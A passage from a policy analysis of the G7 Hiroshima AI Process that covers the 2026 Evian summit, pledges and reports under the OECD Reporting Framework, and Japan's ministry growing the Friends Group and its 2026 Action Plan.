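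Less than three weeks later, the leaders met at Evian, in France, and issued nine texts. Kirton's list of the institutions and G7 initiatives they referred to does not include the HAIP. The leaders discussed AI in two of the texts. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss what the most advanced models could mean for the economy, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about these models.

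The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) supports common standards for assessing AI models in order to measure effects on children's safety. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, treats this as a general agreement to cooperate on AI. The call does not connect the standards with the Reporting Framework. The G7's *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026) does not mention the Friends Group, although the leaders had named it at Kananaskis as a means of helping developing countries.

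At Evian, the leaders welcomed the principles on children's safety that the digital ministers had adopted in Paris, but they did not welcome the HAIP, although it was in the same ministerial declaration. They did not reject it either, and none of the nine texts was about AI as a whole.

On the last day, they also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies, including some the Code was written for, to discuss access to the most advanced models and threats to national security, according to Bitter. Five days before the meeting, he reports, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models. For the other members, dependence on American AI had become an urgent problem that a voluntary reporting scheme could do little to solve.

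### Pledges and reports

More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 by the time the OECD announced it. They included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and SoftBank from the first round, and newcomers such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI. Many were small French companies. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported in 2025 but were not on the list.

The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis. It received 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025, and published them together on 2 October. Fifteen came from organisations that had not reported before, and nine were French. Four more organisations reported for the first time in November.

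The pledges did not reliably predict who would report. By late November, only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged appeared in the OECD's table with a new report, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI had pledged but did not appear with one. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT had reported without being on the list of pledges, and Google appears to have filed a new report as well.

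Organisations that have not yet reported can submit a report to the OECD at any time. The OECD has extended the period for its next analysis, which will now draw on reports submitted by 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

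## How has Japan's ministry kept the process going?

Since Japan's presidency ended, MIC has kept the HAIP going mainly by recruiting more countries to support it and bringing them together in Tokyo about once a year. The Friends Group grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 70 in August 2026. There is much less evidence that the group has led members to change their policies or persuaded companies to report.

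### What MIC could do without the chair

From January 2024, MIC could argue for the HAIP in G7 digital meetings, but it no longer set the agenda. MIC's *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a briefing for an expert panel, reports that under Canada's presidency, Japan asked the other members to continue the work and concentrated on widening use of the Reporting Framework and bringing more countries into the Friends Group.

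MIC sent Noriko Horiuchi, its vice-minister, to the ministerial meeting in Montréal in December 2025, where she stressed the importance of promoting the HAIP, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025). MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records that in Paris the following May, she wanted to bring more developing countries into the Friends Group and use the revised questionnaire to attract smaller firms. In their declaration, the ministers welcomed the group's expansion, though it is unclear how much Japan had to argue for that.

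France reconvened the digital ministers online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of the most advanced models. MIC's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, argued that the HAIP must respond quickly to new risks. In its chair's statement, France listed the Reporting Framework, international standards bodies and an OECD working group among existing work that the G7 could use, according to Akinai (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. This returned the HAIP to the G7's discussion of frontier AI, though only as one item on a list, four months after the leaders had left it out at Evian.

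MIC also has influence at the OECD, which runs the framework. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to MIC, chairs both the Friends Group and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, according to *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (Iida, 2025). Another MIC negotiator, Teramura, is a vice-chair of the OECD's working group on AI governance. At a GPAI meeting in Paris in November 2025, OECD staff proposed adding tick boxes to the questionnaire and adapting it to different kinds of organisation. According to MIC's record, Teramura asked them to consider smaller firms and to present the reports with readers in mind. Version 2.0 includes both proposals from the OECD staff, so MIC seems to have supported the redesign more than shaped it.

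Some of the work is publicity. MIC runs the HAIP website, where it publishes the agreed texts and membership lists. By February 2026 it had added comments from organisations that had filed reports, according to MIC's *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026). On 17 February, during India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, MIC hosted a 55-minute session with the OECD, Microsoft and the technology company Infosys, which had recently become the first Indian organisation to file a report. Participants discussed how voluntary reporting could complement national rules.

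### The prime minister and the Foreign Ministry

Japan's prime ministers have supported the process mainly by lending it their authority. Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group, and his successor, Shigeru Ishiba, sent a video message to its first Tokyo meeting. Sanae Takaichi announced the second meeting in a message to the New Delhi summit, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). But MIC had published the dates four months earlier.

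Takaichi has been involved with the subject longer than the other two. At a G7 meeting that Japan hosted in 2016, she was MIC's minister and proposed international discussions on principles for AI development, according to *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Takaichi, 2026).

Japan's Foreign Ministry has a small part in the Friends Group. One of its parliamentary vice-ministers gave the closing remarks at the group's second meeting, according to the ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026), and another had done so the year before.

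Most of the AI work by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is broader than the Hiroshima Process. The ministry lists cooperation schemes with India, Southeast Asia and Central Asia, and workshops with the OECD on AI policy in Southeast Asia. It also invited AI officials from seven countries to Japan from 14 to 20 March 2026, a visit that overlapped with the second Tokyo meeting. One of the seven countries was Brazil, which does not belong to the Friends Group but attended that meeting as an observer.

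### How the Friends Group grew

Kishida announced the group in May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. Japan's G7 presidency had ended four months earlier, but Japan was chairing the OECD meeting that year (Nordot, 2024), so he still had a prominent place to launch the group.

Kishida promised that members would work with Japan to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. But MIC describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the HAIP, and does not require members to pass rules or report on their progress. Members exchange information at regular online meetings and at an in-person meeting roughly once a year, according to MIC's *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of its annual white paper.

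The table shows how many had joined by each date, which is always more than the number that attend meetings. The figures come from MIC, except the February 2025 total for the Friends Group, which comes from the institute that hosts the GPAI Tokyo centre.

| Date | Friends Group (countries and regions) | Partners' Community (organisations) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet launched |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
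| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 59 | 30 |
| February 2026 | 62 | 36 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (partners: October) | 70 | 52 |

MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) names the 57 countries and one region, the EU, that make up the October 2025 total. The totals overstate how far the group reaches beyond the G7, because they include all seven G7 countries, the EU and the 24 EU member states outside the G7. Excluding these, the group had 17 members when Kishida launched it and 38 by August 2026.

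New members have changed the group's makeup. Thirty-six of the founding members also belonged to the OECD. Of the 13 countries that joined between the launch and February 2026, ten are in Southeast Asia or Africa, starting with Kenya, Brunei and Nigeria in May 2024, according to MIC's *News & Updates*.

### Two meetings in Tokyo

The group first met in person on 27 and 28 February 2025, three weeks after the OECD opened the Reporting Framework. Iida chaired the meeting for MIC. The group had 55 members by then, and senior officials from about 40 countries and regions attended, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). MIC explained in *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025) that it wanted to work more closely with developing countries, teach their officials about AI policy, and get more AI developers to report.

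The main result was the Partners' Community. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025) lists 16 founding members. Twelve were companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the others were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA, and SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on AI risk. The partners are supposed to help member governments understand and apply the HAIP and encourage more organisations to report. Joining brings no financial or other obligations.

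All 12 companies published a report in 2025. But they had pledged to do so before the community existed, so their reports don't show that the community had any effect.

MIC hosted the second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026 with the OECD and the World Bank. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) reports 190 participants. Only 34 of the group's 66 members took part, including Japan, so attendance fell from almost three-quarters of the membership at the first meeting to about half. But nine countries, including Malaysia, Norway and Peru, sent ministers or people of similar rank, whereas MIC had described the first meeting as one for senior officials. Partners attended at a higher rate than governments, with 32 of the 38 taking part.

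At the meeting, the OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people from developing countries. The members produced an Action Plan for the coming year.

### The Action Plan 2026

In the plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided its work between AI governance (the first three rows below) and putting AI to use in society.

| Action | Who leads it |
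|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles, the Reporting Framework or both | OECD, MIC, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and online information about governance and transparency | MIC, Egypt's communications ministry, Singapore's IMDA (its media and communications regulator), and 15 partners |
| Studies of how the HAIP fits with other governance frameworks | MIC, IMDA, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea |
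| Sharing examples of how AI is used, and related policies | MIC, the UN Development Programme, the GPAI centres, and nine other partners |
| AI Academy courses in Japan for members | World Bank, MIC |
| Training programmes for young people | Asian Productivity Organization, JICA, Microsoft, the GPAI centres |

MIC leads or helps to lead five of the six actions. Only three other governments (Thailand, Egypt and Singapore) lead any, so the group still depends heavily on Japan.

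The studies could help companies that work in several countries, which may have to follow several sets of guidance with different headings and vocabulary. MIC and IMDA are comparing the Code with the AI governance guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to show where the two correspond. Iida considers most of their content equivalent, although ASEAN's guide also makes recommendations to governments. Fayston, the school that filed one of the first HAIP reports, plans a similar comparison with the rules for running and accrediting schools.

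Thailand planned a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan's Foreign Ministry to test a toolkit for governments that want to apply the OECD's AI Principles. SaferAI planned one on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, a topic closer to the Code's original concerns than most of the plan.

Many of the other entries describe what partners were already doing. Autodesk, an American software company, mentions the 40 or so documents it has published about AI features in its products, and Anthropic its Transparency Hub and HAIP reports. The plan has no target for new reports and no way to check what the leaders of each action deliver. At least one promise has been kept, since the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, now has a web page on the HAIP.

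Friends Group members kept the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI throughout the plan, nine months after G7 leaders had dropped it at Kananaskis. Takaichi and MIC's minister also used the phrase at the meeting. Because the G7 countries belong to the Friends Group, they now support some texts that use the phrase and others that don't.

The GPAI centres in the table include the Tokyo centre that Japan was planning in 2023. It opened on 1 July 2024 at NICT, a national research institute, partly to support research in line with the Guiding Principles and the Code, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). One of the four themes of a workshop in May 2025 was how to make governance frameworks work together, and participants proposed a detailed map of the overlaps between the HAIP, American and EU guidance, and international standards. The centre's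 head, Yuko Harayama, also spoke at the first Friends Group meeting and moderated discussions at the second. In the Action Plan, the centre works on knowledge sharing and student communities but has no part in the workshops on the Reporting Framework.

### Did membership change anything?

Reports filed by organisations in member countries are the clearest test. By the end of 2025, 25 organisations had filed one. Twenty were from Japan, the United States, Canada and Germany, and Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. More than 45 members outside the G7 had none, although the first version's eligibility rule excluded some of them.

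Infosys is the most promising case. It joined the Partners' Community and filed its report within about two months of each other. But India was also preparing to host the AI summit, which gave Infosys a separate reason to take part.

The 2026 reports do not suggest a stronger effect. Nine of the 31 reports from October came from France, which held the G7 chair, and seven came from Japan, the same number as in April 2025. Akinai sensibly concludes that a larger Friends Group does not by itself lead to more reporting. University of Tokyo researchers heard in interviews, which Iida summarises, that even companies that reported had trouble convincing their executives it was worthwhile, partly because few people knew about the HAIP.

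Evidence of policy changes is even weaker. Japan has revised its own guidelines for businesses partly in response to the HAIP discussions, most recently in March 2026, but Japan started the process. ASEAN's guide resembles the Code, though Iida traces the shared approach to the OECD's AI Principles, on which both build. MIC's 2026 white paper describes the group's meetings and growth but names no member that changed a law or guideline after joining.

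Supporters can reasonably answer that the group was never meant to impose rules. At the first meeting, Harayama said it differs from other international frameworks because involvement is voluntary and carries no legal obligations. This lets countries with very different laws discuss AI together, and gives developing countries some access to work that the G7 began without them. More demanding agreements can fail. At the G20's digital meetings in September 2025, for example, opposition from the United States and others prevented a ministerial declaration, according to Iida. The United States does belong to the Friends Group.

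But because the bar for joining is low, membership reveals little about what a government intends to do. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia all sent ministers or people of similar rank to Tokyo in March 2026. Four months later they became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new China-led body based in Shanghai, as Starr (2026) reported in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*. This isn't inconsistent, because the Friends Group doesn't ask its members to choose, but it makes the membership total a poor measure of support for the G7's approach over others.
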